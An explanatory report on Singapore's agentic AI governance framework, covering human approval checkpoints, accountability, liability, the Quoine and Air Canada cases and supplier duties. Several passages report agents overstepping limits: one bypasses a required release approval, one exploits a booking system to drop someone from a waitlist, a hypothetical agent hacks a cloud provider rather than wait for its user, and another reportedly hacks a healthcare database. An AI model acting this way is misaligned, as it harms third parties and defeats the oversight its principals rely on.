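# Human accountability and approval checkpoints for AI agents in Singapore's guidance

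## The framework and the agents it covers

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* is guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) for organisations that use AI agents. IMDA published the first version in January 2026. The current text is version 1.5, dated 20 May 2026 and updated on 5 June. The framework's main principle is that organisations and people remain accountable for what their agents do. To apply this principle, IMDA asks organisations to require human approval at certain points in an agent's work.

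### What an AI agent is

There is no agreed definition of an AI agent. IMDA works from the features agents commonly share. They plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal a user has set. The framework focuses on agents built on generative AI models, usually a large language model, and leaves aside older software agents that follow fixed rules.

An online retailer might use an agent to handle refunds. When a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken, the agent reads the message, finds the order, checks the purchase date against the returns policy, calculates the refund, instructs the payment system to send it and replies to the customer. An ordinary chatbot could explain the returns policy, but a staff member would still have to make the payment.

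The two differ mostly in the agent's tools, which connect it to other systems and let it write to files and databases, control devices or carry out transactions. The refund agent has one tool for the order database, another for payments and a third for email. The language model turns the customer's complaint into a series of steps. Written instructions set the agent's role and limits, and a memory may hold earlier exchanges with the same customer. In version 1.5, IMDA added controls and logging to this list of core components. Human approval is one of the controls, so IMDA now treats it as part of how an agent is built.

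An agent's mistakes have direct effects because it acts. IMDA names five kinds of harm, and the refund agent could cause all of them. It could pay the wrong sum (an erroneous action) or pay without seeking the approval company policy requires (an unauthorised one). It could also treat some groups of customers more generously than others, disclose a customer's personal details, or overwhelm the payment system with repeated requests. Adding a second agent creates further problems. In one of IMDA's examples, a customer support agent offers refunds to settle complaints quickly while a revenue protection agent blocks refunds above a certain threshold.

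### Action-space and autonomy

How much an agent can do depends on its action-space and its autonomy, which IMDA treats as separate properties. Action-space is the range of actions open to the agent, which depends on its tools and the permissions on them. Autonomy is the degree to which the agent decides how to pursue its goal.

The retailer sets the refund agent's action-space when it connects the systems. With read access to the order database, the agent can look up the kettle but change nothing. Write access would let it mark the kettle as returned, and a payment tool would let it act outside the company. What IMDA calls a computer use agent has the widest action-space, because it operates a computer and browser much as a person does, by clicking, scrolling and typing. It needs no purpose-built connection to each system, so the retailer would find it much harder to list in advance everything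 the agent might do.

An agent's permissions also depend on other systems to enforce them. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) describes an agent that a user had asked to book a gym class in Australia. The agent found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waitlist. Presumably nobody had meant to let it do this, but the booking system didn't block it.

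An agent's autonomy depends first on its instructions. The retailer could write a standard procedure (check the date, check the photograph, refund the purchase price, send this letter) and confine the agent to it. It could instead tell the agent to resolve complaints fairly and leave the steps open, in which case the agent might offer a replacement, a partial refund or a voucher. According to IMDA, most business deployments combine fixed rules with some autonomy.

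The two properties can vary separately. A refund agent with access to every system in the company has little autonomy if it must follow a script and wait for a person at each step. Another might have complete freedom in how it investigates a complaint but be unable to pay anyone.

### Four levels of human involvement

An agent's autonomy also depends on how closely people are involved while it works. IMDA distinguishes four levels of involvement, drawing on work published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. The table applies them to the refund agent, using illustrative sums.

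| Level | What people do | The refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | Review and approve every action | A member of staff approves each step, from opening the order record to sending the reply |
| Agent and human collaborate | Approve significant steps, such as a database change or a payment; take over or pause the work at any time | The agent investigates alone but stops before every payment, and staff can take over a case midway |
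| Agent operates, human approves | Approve only critical steps or deal with failures, such as a payment above a set amount | The agent pays refunds of up to 100 dollars alone and stops for larger ones, or when a payment fails |
| Agent operates, human observes | Approve nothing during the task; possibly audit afterwards | The agent pays every refund it finds to be due, and staff check a sample of the records the following week |

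At the first level in version 1.0 of IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the human "directs and approves" every step. In version 1.5, the human reviews and approves every action, which leaves the agent to initiate actions. The older wording arguably suits the label "human operates" better, since operating involves more than reviewing proposals.

The middle two levels differ less than their names suggest. Both require the agent to stop for approval, one at "significant" steps and the other at "critical" steps. For refunds, the difference depends largely on the approval threshold the retailer chooses. If the threshold is zero, a person must approve every payment. If it is higher than the price of anything in the shop, people deal only with failures, and the arrangement is close to mere observation.

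The level alone does not determine how much harm an agent can do, because its action-space also matters. Suppose one agent works under observation only, but its payment system refuses any refund above 20 dollars. That agent puts less money at risk on each case than one that needs approval only for refunds above 5,000 dollars.

One agent can also work at several levels, depending on the task. Dayos, an automation company in an IMDA case study, lets its IT support agent reset passwords without an engineer and audits a selection of the resets every two weeks. When the same agent diagnoses a failed connection between two systems, a qualified engineer has to approve the repair. It therefore makes more sense to assign a level to each action than to the agent as a whole.

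### Origins, status and versions

On the web page for its *Updated Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), IMDA says it drives Singapore's digital transformation and also administers licences and issues guidelines and codes of practice. The framework is one of these guidelines. In *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, a note from the law firm Bird & Bird, Chan describes compliance as voluntary but adds that organisations remain legally accountable for how their agents behave. The government told Parliament in October 2026 that it was reviewing how to strengthen its existing frameworks for agents, as Tan (2026) reported in *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*.

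The framework is for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build them in-house or buy them, so it is relevant well beyond technology companies. IMDA would regard the retailer as the deployer of its refund agent, even though the retailer may have bought it as a finished product and have no engineer who understands the model inside it.

The agentic framework builds on the Model AI Governance Framework of 2020, which set out responsible practices for organisations using AI in general. Stephenson Harwood's *Launch of a New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, another law firm's note, lists two steps between them. The first was AI Verify in 2022, a testing framework and toolkit that IMDA developed with the Personal Data Protection Commission so that companies could assess their systems against recognised principles. The second was a framework for generative AI in 2024.

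Josephine Teo, the Minister for Digital Development and Information, launched the agentic version at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 22 January 2026. In its launch statement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), her ministry (MDDI) called it the first in the world to offer enterprises a comprehensive guide to deploying agents responsibly. The ministry described it as a living document and invited organisations to submit comments and case studies.

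Version 1.5 followed four months later. It incorporates feedback from more than 60 companies and is about twice as long as its predecessor. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) highlights three subjects on which industry feedback shaped the text: systems of several agents, agents supplied by third parties, and automation bias (the tendency to over-trust a system that has been reliable so far). IMDA also added a distinction between companies that provide a platform for agents and those that build the finished system, and expanded its advice on the skills that staff may lose when agents take over their routine work.

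Much of the added length consists of case studies. Rajah & Tann Asia's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies* counts more than ten. The contributors include the bank OCBC, the pharmaceutical company MSD, the technology companies Tencent, Google and Workday, and GovTech, the agency that builds the government's digital services. IMDA supplied one on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant released with few security controls. The cases are useful mainly as illustrations, because most of them describe what an organisation set up, in terms it was willing to publish, and give few figures on how often the human reviewers caught a mistake. The figures that do appear tend to measure savings. For example, Cyber Sierra, a compliance software company, reports that its agent cut a questionnaire task from more than 100 hours to 15 minutes.

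No later version of the framework appears to have come out by early December 2026, but new guidance has been published in separate documents. On 14 October, IMDA launched a starter kit for testing agents, which Chee describes as building on the January framework. The kit covers whether an agent reached the right result, which tools it used, what information it accessed and whether it kept to its permissions. On 6 November, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (2026) issued an advisory with GovTech and IMDA on the safe use of personal AI agents.

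### The four dimensions

IMDA arranges its recommendations under four headings, which it calls dimensions:

- **Assess and bound the risks upfront.** An organisation decides whether a task suits an agent at all, and limits the agent's tools, data and freedom before it starts work.
- **Make humans meaningfully accountable.** The organisation allocates responsibilities inside and outside the company, and designs human oversight that stays effective over time.
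- **Implement technical controls and processes.** Developers and deployers build in safeguards, test the agent before release, introduce it gradually and monitor it afterwards.
- **Enable end-user responsibility.** The organisation tells the people who use the agent what it can do and whom to contact when it fails, and trains those who rely on it in their work.

The following sections cover human accountability and end-user responsibility. They discuss risk limits and technical controls only where human oversight depends on them, which is fairly often. For example, a reviewer can hardly approve a payment in advance if the software lets the agent make it without asking.

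### Control at scale

Senior Minister of State Jasmin Lau stated the government's position on accountability in Parliament on 4 November 2026: "Agents can act for us, but they cannot answer for us," as reported in AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026). In the framework, IMDA likewise calls for meaningful human control and oversight throughout an agent's life, but it concedes that continuous oversight of every workflow becomes "impractical at scale".

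For example, suppose the retailer's refund agent handles 2,000 requests a day, each request takes four actions, and a member of staff needs half a minute to approve an action. Approving everything would take about 67 hours of work a day, or more than eight full-time staff, so the agent would save little work. Now suppose staff approve only payments above 100 dollars, and one request in twenty exceeds that sum. One person could handle the 100 approvals in under an hour, but the other 1,900 requests would go through without anyone checking them first.

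Hiring more reviewers would not necessarily solve the problem. IMDA warns that agents can act too fast for people to catch an unauthorised action before it does harm, and that continuous monitoring can wear down people's attention. It recommends reserving human approval for what it calls significant checkpoints, auditing whether those approvals still work, and using automated monitoring for the rest. The retailer remains accountable for all 2,000 decisions, including the 1,900 that no employee approved.

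## What it means to say that humans remain accountable

The retailer's accountability for refunds no employee approved does not by itself determine what it must do when a refund is wrong, or whether a customer could sue over it. Both questions depend on the difference between accountability, responsibility and liability.

### Accountability, responsibility and liability

Accountability means having to explain an outcome, put it right and bear the consequences. Responsibility is a task or duty that belongs to a particular person, team or company. Liability is a legal obligation to pay compensation or a penalty, and it depends on statutes, contracts and court decisions.

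Suppose the refund agent sends 4,000 dollars to the wrong customer. The product team was responsible for testing the agent before release, and a finance clerk was responsible for checking large payments. Whichever of them made the mistake, the retailer is accountable to the customer who is still waiting for the money. It has to find out what happened and pay the refund. Liability concerns whether the retailer also owes that customer compensation for the overdraft fees they ran up while waiting.

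A company may have to answer for an outcome without being liable for it. If the agent sends a curt and confusing refusal to a customer who has no right to a refund, the retailer owes an explanation and perhaps an apology, but probably no money. Conversely, under strict liability, a company may have to pay compensation even though everyone in it did their job properly.

IMDA assigns accountability in a single sentence of the framework, stating that both deployers and their human overseers "remain accountable" for what an agent does. It then suggests how an organisation might divide responsibilities among its teams, and advises it to settle obligations with outside suppliers by contract, but does not say who must compensate whom. In its advice on human oversight, IMDA mentions liability only as a reason to require approval, listing "actions that may trigger liability" among its examples of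 actions that need it.

IMDA covers liability in a separate discussion paper, *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), published in May, the same month as version 1.5. The paper summarises the views of a working group of more than 20 members of Singapore's legal community. They considered private law, which governs claims between people and companies, and made no specific policy recommendations. The two documents don't use terms entirely consistently, because "legal responsibility" in the paper's title means liability.

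The government's November advisory on personal AI agents separates responsibility from liability more clearly, attaching conditions only to liability. EconoTimes' *Singapore Advisory Flags Legal Risks as Personal AI Agents Act* (2026) reports that the agencies told users they remain responsible for how they use agents, and that they may be liable for what the agents do, depending on the circumstances and the applicable laws.

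### The argument for the deployer's accountability

IMDA never sets out its reasoning in one place, but the framework and the discussion paper together suggest an argument like this:

1. An AI agent cannot answer for anything.
2. The deployer chose to use the agent and set its limits.
3. Whoever makes those choices should answer for what results from them.
4. Therefore the deployer, and the people who oversee the agent for it, answer for what the agent does.

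Few people dispute that an agent cannot be held accountable for its actions. In the discussion paper, IMDA notes that agents are neither human nor legal persons. Chang (2026) writes in a newspaper commentary, *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?*, that an agent cannot "be sued, jailed or struck off". An agent can produce something that looks like an explanation, but IMDA warns that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully reflect what led to the action. The refund agent could perhaps reverse a mistaken payment, but it has no money of its own, so the retailer would have to pay any compensation.

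The deployer's choices are easy to identify in the retailer's case. The retailer decided to automate refunds, connected the payment tool, wrote the instructions and set 100 dollars as the amount above which a person must approve a refund. IMDA also asks organisations to evaluate the residual risk, which is the risk left after all the safeguards, and to decide whether they can accept it. A retailer that follows this advice will have accepted a certain number of wrong refunds in advance, so it can hardly disown them when they occur. The case for holding the deployer accountable is weaker if it bought a finished agent whose settings it cannot see or change, because the supplier made some of the relevant choices.

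IMDA does not state the principle that connects making a choice with being accountable for its results, but the principle is familiar from employment. Employers answer to customers for the mistakes of staff they selected, trained and supervised, and they usually cannot avoid responsibility by showing that the employee acted foolishly.

The argument for accountability is stronger for organisations than for individual overseers, whom IMDA includes in the same sentence. The finance clerk only approves or rejects payments, and did not choose the agent, connect the payment tool or set the threshold. How much the clerk should be answerable for as a result of that decision is a separate problem.

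### When nobody could foresee the act

A person can choose to use an agent without choosing what it does. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" created by machines that learn. We normally hold people responsible for an act only if they could know what was happening and control it. Matthias argued that the makers and operators of a learning machine may be unable, in principle, to predict its behaviour. It would then be unfair to blame them, and the machine cannot be blamed either.

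Members of IMDA's working group discussed a real incident that seems to fit. An agent had fixed a bug in a company's software and tried to release the fix. The head of engineering had to authorise any release but was off work in another time zone. The agent found a way around the approval requirement and released the fix.

The group also considered a harder, hypothetical case. Alice uses a personal assistant agent supplied by Company Y, and tells it to ask her before it does anything sensitive or high-impact. She then instructs it to sign her up for a popular class that opens for booking at midnight. The agent needs her details, which are in a document stored with a cloud provider, but the provider's service is down for maintenance. The agent hacks into the provider's servers, disrupting the service and exposing other customers' documents, and some of those customers become victims of identity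 theft. The agent's written reasoning shows that it classed the hack as high-impact and would normally have consulted Alice, but did not because it assumed she was asleep and the class might fill up.

Alice had given a sensible instruction, and the cloud provider had taken industry-standard security measures. The group accepted that the incident could have happened even if everyone in the chain had taken reasonable care.

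Some members replied that people who build, deploy and use today's agents already know that they behave unpredictably, so anyone who goes ahead has accepted the possibility of a surprise, even without knowing what it will be. They added that an agent's autonomy is a design choice, since somebody decided to give Alice's agent a web browser and let it work through the night.

The way the two incidents began makes this reply more convincing. In both, the agent needed permission from a person who was unavailable. That situation is predictable, and IMDA's framework recommends that systems deny an action by default when human supervisors are unreachable. The framework also favours controls built into the system over written instructions, which an agent may bypass. Alice's safeguard was a written instruction. Even without foreseeing the hack, someone could have seen that an instruction to ask first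 might fail at midnight. Technical blocks can fail too, and the engineering agent got around one.

The reply also works better for accountability than for blame. A company can investigate an incident, explain it to the people affected and repair the damage whether or not it could have predicted what happened. If neither Company Y nor Alice bears the cost, it stays with the customers whose identities were stolen, who had no part in choosing the agent or its limits.

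Courts generally do not hold someone liable just because they knew that something might go wrong. In negligence, as the discussion paper explains, the claimant must show that the *type* of harm was reasonably foreseeable, but not the *manner* in which it came about. A company that deploys a trading agent might not foresee the agent stealing from other users' accounts. But the company could still foresee financial loss, if only from bad trades, and the theft may count as another way of causing that type of harm. Alice's case is less clear, because hacking a server is very different from booking a class. If it were enough to know that agents sometimes behave unexpectedly, every kind of harm would be foreseeable and the requirement would no longer limit liability.

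It is also hard to say who knowingly accepted the risk. Company Y's terms of use warned that the agent "may sometimes take unexpected actions" and made users responsible for them. If such a general warning were enough, every company in the chain could issue one, leaving all the risk with Alice, who understands the technology least. The group was concerned about this outcome. The reply is fairest to deployers that had real information about how the agent fails and some power to restrict it, such as a bank that tested its agent for months.

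### What the statutes and the common law add

In October 2025, before the framework existed, the MP Andre Low asked what specific plan the government had to regulate agentic AI and whether it would seek new legal powers. MDDI (2025) replied that broad legislation already covers many AI risks, naming the Personal Data Protection Act, the Workplace Fairness Act and the Broadcasting Act. It also pointed to guidelines for healthcare, finance and the legal sector, and to laws against specific harms, such as a ban on certain manipulated content about election candidates. It called human and organisational accountability "central" to Singapore's approach.

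These statutes can apply to agents because they impose duties on people and organisations, whatever tools they use. The retailer has to protect its customers' personal data whether a clerk or the refund agent is handling it. In this respect the law already requires what the framework recommends, and breaches carry penalties. However, the ministry was still calling one of the three statutes, the Workplace Fairness Act, "upcoming" in July 2026.

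Each statute deals with a particular kind of harm, and an ordinary mistaken payment may fall outside all of them. The injured party then has to rely on the common law, the body of rules that judges develop case by case. The working group concentrated on two parts of it:

- **Contract.** The parties can agree in advance who bears which losses. A company whose agent buys supplies might, for instance, negotiate a right to cancel any purchase within a week. Ordinarily, though, only the parties to a contract can enforce it, so the victims of identity theft in Alice's case could not rely on a promise that Company Y had made to her.
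- **Negligence.** Here the victim needs no contract, but must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell below the required standard and caused a loss that was not too remote.

Singapore's product liability rules cover only limited categories, such as consumer goods that breach safety standards, and do not cover losses arising from AI. A European Union directive covers defective AI systems placed on the EU market after 9 December 2026. The group considered the law of agency only briefly. A legal agent is a person who acts for another, and the group agreed that AI agents are not persons.

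A majority of the group thought the common law could deal with many cases, with some adaptation. Its members were less optimistic about claimants, who might have to use the defendants' technical records to show whether the harm came from the model's training, the system's design, a tool or the user's own instructions. Some members thought this close to impossible. A deployer may therefore be accountable under the framework, and perhaps liable in principle, while a customer with a modest loss cannot afford to prove that liability.

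### Whose knowledge counts when a program makes a contract

Singapore's highest court, the Court of Appeal, has already considered contracts that no person approved. *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) concerned 13 cryptocurrency trades on a platform run by Quoine, where B2C2, a trading company, used software that needed very little human involvement.

In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but failed to update one of its programs, which lost access to outside market prices. B2C2's software had a fallback price for when Quoine's platform had too few orders to calculate one from. The software's designer had set it at 10 bitcoin for one ether, when the market rate was around 0.04. The software sold ether at about that price to two other users, whose positions the platform was closing automatically, and B2C2 received roughly 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether. Quoine noticed the next day and reversed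 the trades, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine relied on the doctrine of unilateral mistake, under which a contract may fail if one side is mistaken about it and the other side knows. Nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades as they happened, so the majority looked at what the software's designer knew. He had not expected such a mistake or written the program to exploit one, so the contracts stood, and Quoine had broken its agreement with B2C2 by cancelling them.

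The programmer's state of mind is relevant up to the moment of the contract, according to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading*. IMDA's discussion paper describes a shorter period, saying that the majority looked at the programmer's state of mind when writing the program. *Algorithmic Contracts*, an article from the Singapore Law Review, explains that the doctrine also covers a programmer or user who realises, between the writing of the program and the contract, that the other side may be mistaken and lets the program run in order to profit.

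How far the judgment applies to AI agents is uncertain. The majority attached importance to the fact that B2C2's software was deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output. RPC's *Singapore Court of Appeal issues landmark decision in first cryptocurrency related trial* likewise traces the focus on the programmer to the idea that an algorithm stays within parameters the programmer set. An agent that chooses its own steps may do something that no programmer or user considered.

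Suppose the retailer has a purchasing agent, and a supplier accidentally lists 100-dollar kettles at one dollar each. The agent orders 5,000 of them. Nobody at the retailer told it to look for pricing errors, and nobody knew about the order. Under the majority's approach, the supplier might struggle to show that any person knew of the mistake, and the retailer would keep the benefit of a decision that none of its people made. Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, would have asked whether a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have seen the trades as the result of a gross error. That approach would help the supplier because it does not depend on what anyone was thinking. The working group was concerned that it would make contracts less certain.

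The rule about letting a program run is easier to apply to agents. If the retailer's staff noticed the pattern in the kettle orders and let the agent continue, they could not plausibly blame the software. Refusing to look at the agent's records would probably be a poor defence too, since the doctrine can extend to what people ought to have known. But these points concern whether a contract stands, and *Quoine* offers much less guidance on who should compensate a stranger whom an agent has injured.

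### A chatbot's false promise

The best-known case about a company denying responsibility for its software is a small Canadian one, the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). In November 2022, Jake Moffatt booked an Air Canada flight after a grandmother's death. According to the decision, a chatbot on the airline's website had suggested that Moffatt could apply for the reduced bereavement fare retroactively. Air Canada did not allow this and refused the refund.

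Air Canada argued that the chatbot was legally separate from the company and responsible for what it told customers. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", as Chang recounts, and treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website. It found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. According to Business Law Today, Moffatt received about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees, and the tribunal did not expect consumers to check one part of a website against another.

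The ruling supports the claim that software cannot be held responsible for its own actions, and it shows that a company may be liable for a statement that none of its employees wrote or approved. It came from a small claims tribunal in British Columbia, not a court, and does not bind Singapore's courts. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes the ruling as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools.

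An agent that had promised Moffatt the discount and then paid it out would raise few new problems, because the airline would still be dealing directly with its own customer. The ruling is less useful for Alice's case. Air Canada could easily have foreseen that a wrong answer about fares would cost a passenger money, and the person who lost money had asked the question. In Alice's case, the identity theft victims had no dealings with her or Company Y, and nobody had requested the act that harmed them.

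No Singapore court appears to have ruled, as of early December 2026, on harm caused by an agent built on a language model.

### What ministers told Parliament in 2026

With so little case law, several MPs asked the government to say more about what accountability requires. On 6 May, Sylvia Lim asked how the government would ensure "meaningful human accountability" for agents that deal with the public when nothing explicitly requires companies to disclose them. She also asked what would cause it to replace voluntary guidance with enforceable standards in high-risk sectors.

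MDDI (2026) replied that organisations should not allow high-stakes or irreversible actions without human review, and that the framework encourages organisations to tell users upfront when they are dealing with an agent. It did not say what would trigger binding rules, but said it would keep monitoring how different sectors use agents.

The ministry's answer is more about oversight than accountability. Human review may stop a bad action beforehand, but it does not establish who will explain and correct the ones that get through. Disclosure matters here because a customer who does not know that an agent rejected her refund is less likely to ask whether it misread her photograph, or to insist that a person look at the case again. The ministry leaves disclosure to each company's good practice.

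Alex Yeo asked more narrowly whether the ministry would mandate meaningful human oversight of fully automated decisions that materially affect people, such as decisions about employment. MDDI (2026) did not commit to this in its reply of 7 July. It said the need for regulation depends on how an organisation deploys the technology, what harm may result and whether existing measures deal with that harm. It gave the example of employers, who must comply with fair employment requirements even when they use AI tools.

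In the employment example, the law regulates the result, so an employer whose agent rejects applicants unfairly may be held accountable. That does not mean a person must review each rejection first. This may disadvantage applicants, because unfairness in an automated process can be hard to detect from a single rejection.

In August, Cai Yinzhou asked what standard of care (the level of caution needed to avoid negligence) applies to the deployers of agents that act without human review of individual decisions. MDDI (2026) answered on 5 August by referring to the framework, under which organisations should designate oversight roles and have controls that match the system's risks and autonomy. It referred Cai to the July reply on the possibility of mandatory requirements.

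The answer describes good governance but does not state a legal standard. That may be unavoidable, since courts decide the standard of care in negligence on the facts. A judge might well treat the framework as some evidence of what a careful deployer does, but the ministry did not say so. The working group could not fix the standard either. Its general view was that a company falls short if it does not put sufficient safeguards on what it controls, but it found the "reasonable" level of safeguards difficult to determine.

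The subject came up again in October, after an OpenAI agent hacked into an Australian national healthcare database. According to Tan (2026), Josephine Teo told Parliament that no Singapore agency had received a report of a similar attack by an unsupervised agent. Her ministry also described a review to MPs, but it had announced one in almost the same words in its reply of October 2025. In the meantime, the government had published the framework but had introduced no general legal duty specific to agents. CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026) likewise reported that stronger measures were still under study.

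Individual regulators will probably take some of the next steps. The Monetary Authority of Singapore intends to consult financial firms in 2027 on what further guidance they need for agents. The government is still assessing whether Singapore may eventually need a national registry of agents, according to AsiaOne, while GovTech is building an internal registry that records which public officer is responsible for each agent.

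## How responsibility is divided among developers, deployers and users

Several companies usually contribute to a single agent. For a retailer's refund agent, one company may have trained the model, another may have built the agent, and a third may run the service that looks up prices. The retailer remains accountable whichever company makes a mistake, but to prevent mistakes and trace their cause, it needs to know what each company agreed to do and which of its own staff were supposed to check for mistakes.

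### The value chain

In the framework, IMDA names six roles in what it calls the agentic AI value chain. It shows them in a diagram but does not define them, so the descriptions in this table follow ordinary industry usage.

| Role | What it does | For the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trains the language model | An AI company whose model reads complaints and plans the steps |
| Platform provider | Offers software on which others build and run agents | A cloud company with an agent-building service |
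| Tooling provider | Supplies tools and the connections to them | A firm whose price service the agent consults |
| System provider or app developer | Combines model, instructions and tools into a finished agent | A software firm that sells refund agents to shops |
| Deployer | Puts the agent to use | The retailer |
| End user | Interacts with the agent or uses it at work | A customer with a broken kettle, or an employee who takes over difficult cases |

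IMDA gives APIs and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) as examples of tooling. APIs let one program request data or actions from another, and MCP is a common standard for connecting agents to tools.

The distinction between platform providers and system providers, which version 1.0 lacked, is useful because the two control different things. A platform provider decides, for instance, whether its service can record every tool an agent uses. The system provider writes the refund agent's instructions and chooses its price service. If the agent refunds goods long after the returns deadline because its instructions omit the deadline, the retailer should complain to the system provider, since the platform provider probably never saw the instructions. IMDA does not always keep to the distinction in version 1.5, though. In its advice on outside suppliers, it uses the term "agentic AI providers", which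 could mean either.

One firm can hold several roles, because each role describes what the firm does for a particular agent. In IMDA's example, an organisation that develops an agent and then deploys it is both system provider and deployer. Dayos, the automation company whose IT support agent resets passwords, holds three roles. It built the agent on its own platform, Hero, and uses it for its own staff's requests. Dayos is therefore platform provider, system provider and deployer, and its employees are the end users. A company in this position has fewer suppliers to hold responsible when something goes wrong, but its teams can still dispute which of them is at fault.

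### Duties inside the deployer

IMDA divides the deployer's internal duties among four groups. It offers the division as an illustration, since companies organise themselves differently.

Key decision makers, such as board members, executives and department heads, set the goals for using agents. They also decide which uses to permit, what data agents may access, how the company manages risk and how staff escalate problems. For example, a retailer's directors might decide that an agent may handle refunds but may not read customers' card numbers.

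Product teams, made up of product managers, designers and engineers, turn that decision into a working system. They specify the agent's design, test it before release, introduce it in stages and monitor it afterwards. IMDA also makes them responsible for teaching users. Cybersecurity teams define the minimum safeguards and give the engineers secure templates to adapt. They also look for weaknesses by attacking the system as an intruder would (red teaming) and by working out in advance how an attack might unfold (threat modelling).

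The fourth group, users, are people who use the agent's output for the organisation's purposes, such as employees making decisions. They have to use the agent responsibly, attend training, follow company policy and report faults promptly. The retailer's customers are also end users, but these workplace duties hardly apply to them. The retailer mostly owes them information.

This scheme does not clearly assign all the necessary work. Nobody on the list is responsible for choosing and supervising suppliers, which may fall to a purchasing department, or for putting things right after a mistake. The product team's monitoring might show that the agent had underpaid some customers, but customer service or finance would have to find and repay them. The finance clerk who approves large refunds is presumably a user, but the general duties of a user include little about how to do that job.

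IMDA also assigns duties to groups, which can make it unclear who is responsible at a given time. If twelve people share the task of monitoring the refund agent, each may assume that someone else is watching it on a Sunday. A company can avoid this by making one named person responsible for each agent.

### How PwC Singapore divides the work

PwC Singapore, part of an international network of professional services firms, does something like this in a case study in version 1.5. It developed a system that drafts the research and analysis sections of internal reports. A user specifies the sections, and three agents, working mostly in sequence, retrieve source material and produce a draft in seconds, using PwC's standard templates. Four roles share responsibility:

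- **The use case owner** confirms that the system meets a legitimate business need and suits its purpose. The owner remains accountable for its responsible use and for having appropriate human oversight in place.
- **The Technology Risk Management Team** helps to assess technology, security and compliance risks. It advises on controls for tools, models, access rights and data sources.
- **The AI Factory**, which built the system, maintains it and its guardrails. It also watches for changes in the underlying model and manages updates.
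- **End users and subject matter specialists** check each draft for accuracy, completeness and consistency with PwC's methods before anyone relies on it.

PwC's main addition to IMDA's scheme is the use case owner. IMDA's decision makers set policy for agents in general, whereas the use case owner is responsible for one application, so a colleague who finds a fault knows whom to approach. It also makes sense for the AI Factory to handle model changes, because a specialist using the system may be unable to tell that its model has changed.

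PwC updates the templates as regulations and markets change, but its description does not assign this work to any of the four roles. If a template cited a repealed rule, the specialist might trust the template because it was official, while the AI Factory might reasonably assume that someone else was responsible for its content.

This is PwC's own account, and it contains no figures on how many errors the specialists found or missed. The task is also fairly easy to govern, because the agents only write drafts and a person reviews each one before use. The retailer's agent, by contrast, pays most refunds without review, so a use case owner there would have to answer for thousands of results that no specialist had seen.

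### What to ask of outside suppliers

PwC could assign its own staff to maintain its agents. A retailer that buys an agent has to rely on another company to maintain it, and IMDA lists the use of outside agents among the factors that make failure more likely. The buyer may not know what information the agent relies on, what it infers from conversations, or how the supplier stores and uses the data.

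IMDA advises deployers to set out obligations in the contract, particularly for security, performance and data protection. The retailer might ask its supplier to guarantee a minimum rate of correct refunds, report any security breach within a day and keep customers' messages out of model training. If the contract leaves gaps, IMDA recommends reconsidering whether the deployment is within the organisation's risk tolerance.

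A guarantee is worth little if the retailer cannot tell whether the supplier has kept it. Deployers should therefore require suppliers to disclose what the agent can do and how they handle data. IMDA also recommends requesting and evaluating certain technical features:

- **Scoped API keys.** An API key is a credential that lets one program use another. A scoped key opens only some functions, so the agent could read orders and issue refunds without being able to change a customer's bank details.
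- **Identity tokens for each agent.** These show which agent made a request. A retailer with a refund agent and a purchasing agent from the same supplier could tell them apart in its records.
- **Logs of tool calls and access history.** These show which tools the agent used and what data it opened. To investigate a wrong refund, the retailer would also want to know what each tool sent back.

If a supplier does not offer such features, IMDA suggests finding an alternative, building the agent in-house, or limiting what the supplier's agent is used for, for example by not giving it sensitive data.

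The pharmaceutical company MSD restricts outside agents by default. When business software comes with its own agent, MSD confines that agent to the vendor's product. MSD reasons that each vendor will have tested its agent on its own system, but perhaps not for actions that cross into other companies' systems. The retailer could do something similar by letting the agent in its customer service software recommend refunds, while staff make the payments in a separate system.

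None of these measures transfers the deployer's accountability to the supplier. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued guidelines on 7 October 2026 that will hold banks, insurers and other financial institutions accountable for AI in the services they deliver, even if a third party developed, operates or provides it, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). Bird & Bird's *Singapore*, a law firm's note on the consultation draft, lists what MAS expected of institutions that rely on vendors, including due diligence, contractual protections, contingency plans and continuing oversight. The final guidelines also call for clear accountability at board and senior management level, as Tan (2026) reports in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector*. The guidelines take effect in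 October 2027, and institutions have until October 2028 to meet some of the expectations.

### Linking an agent to a person

Contracts and internal duties are hard to enforce unless someone can trace an action to the agent that took it, and the agent to a person. Companies already trace employees' actions through individual accounts and access rights, and IMDA recommends doing the same for agents.

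Each agent should have a unique identity that other systems can verify cryptographically. The organisation should tie that identity to a supervising agent, a human user or a department. It should also record the capacity in which the agent acted, because the same agent might issue one refund independently and the next on a manager's instructions. IMDA recommends issuing all identities from a central system, so the organisation can find its agents and remove the identities it no longer needs.

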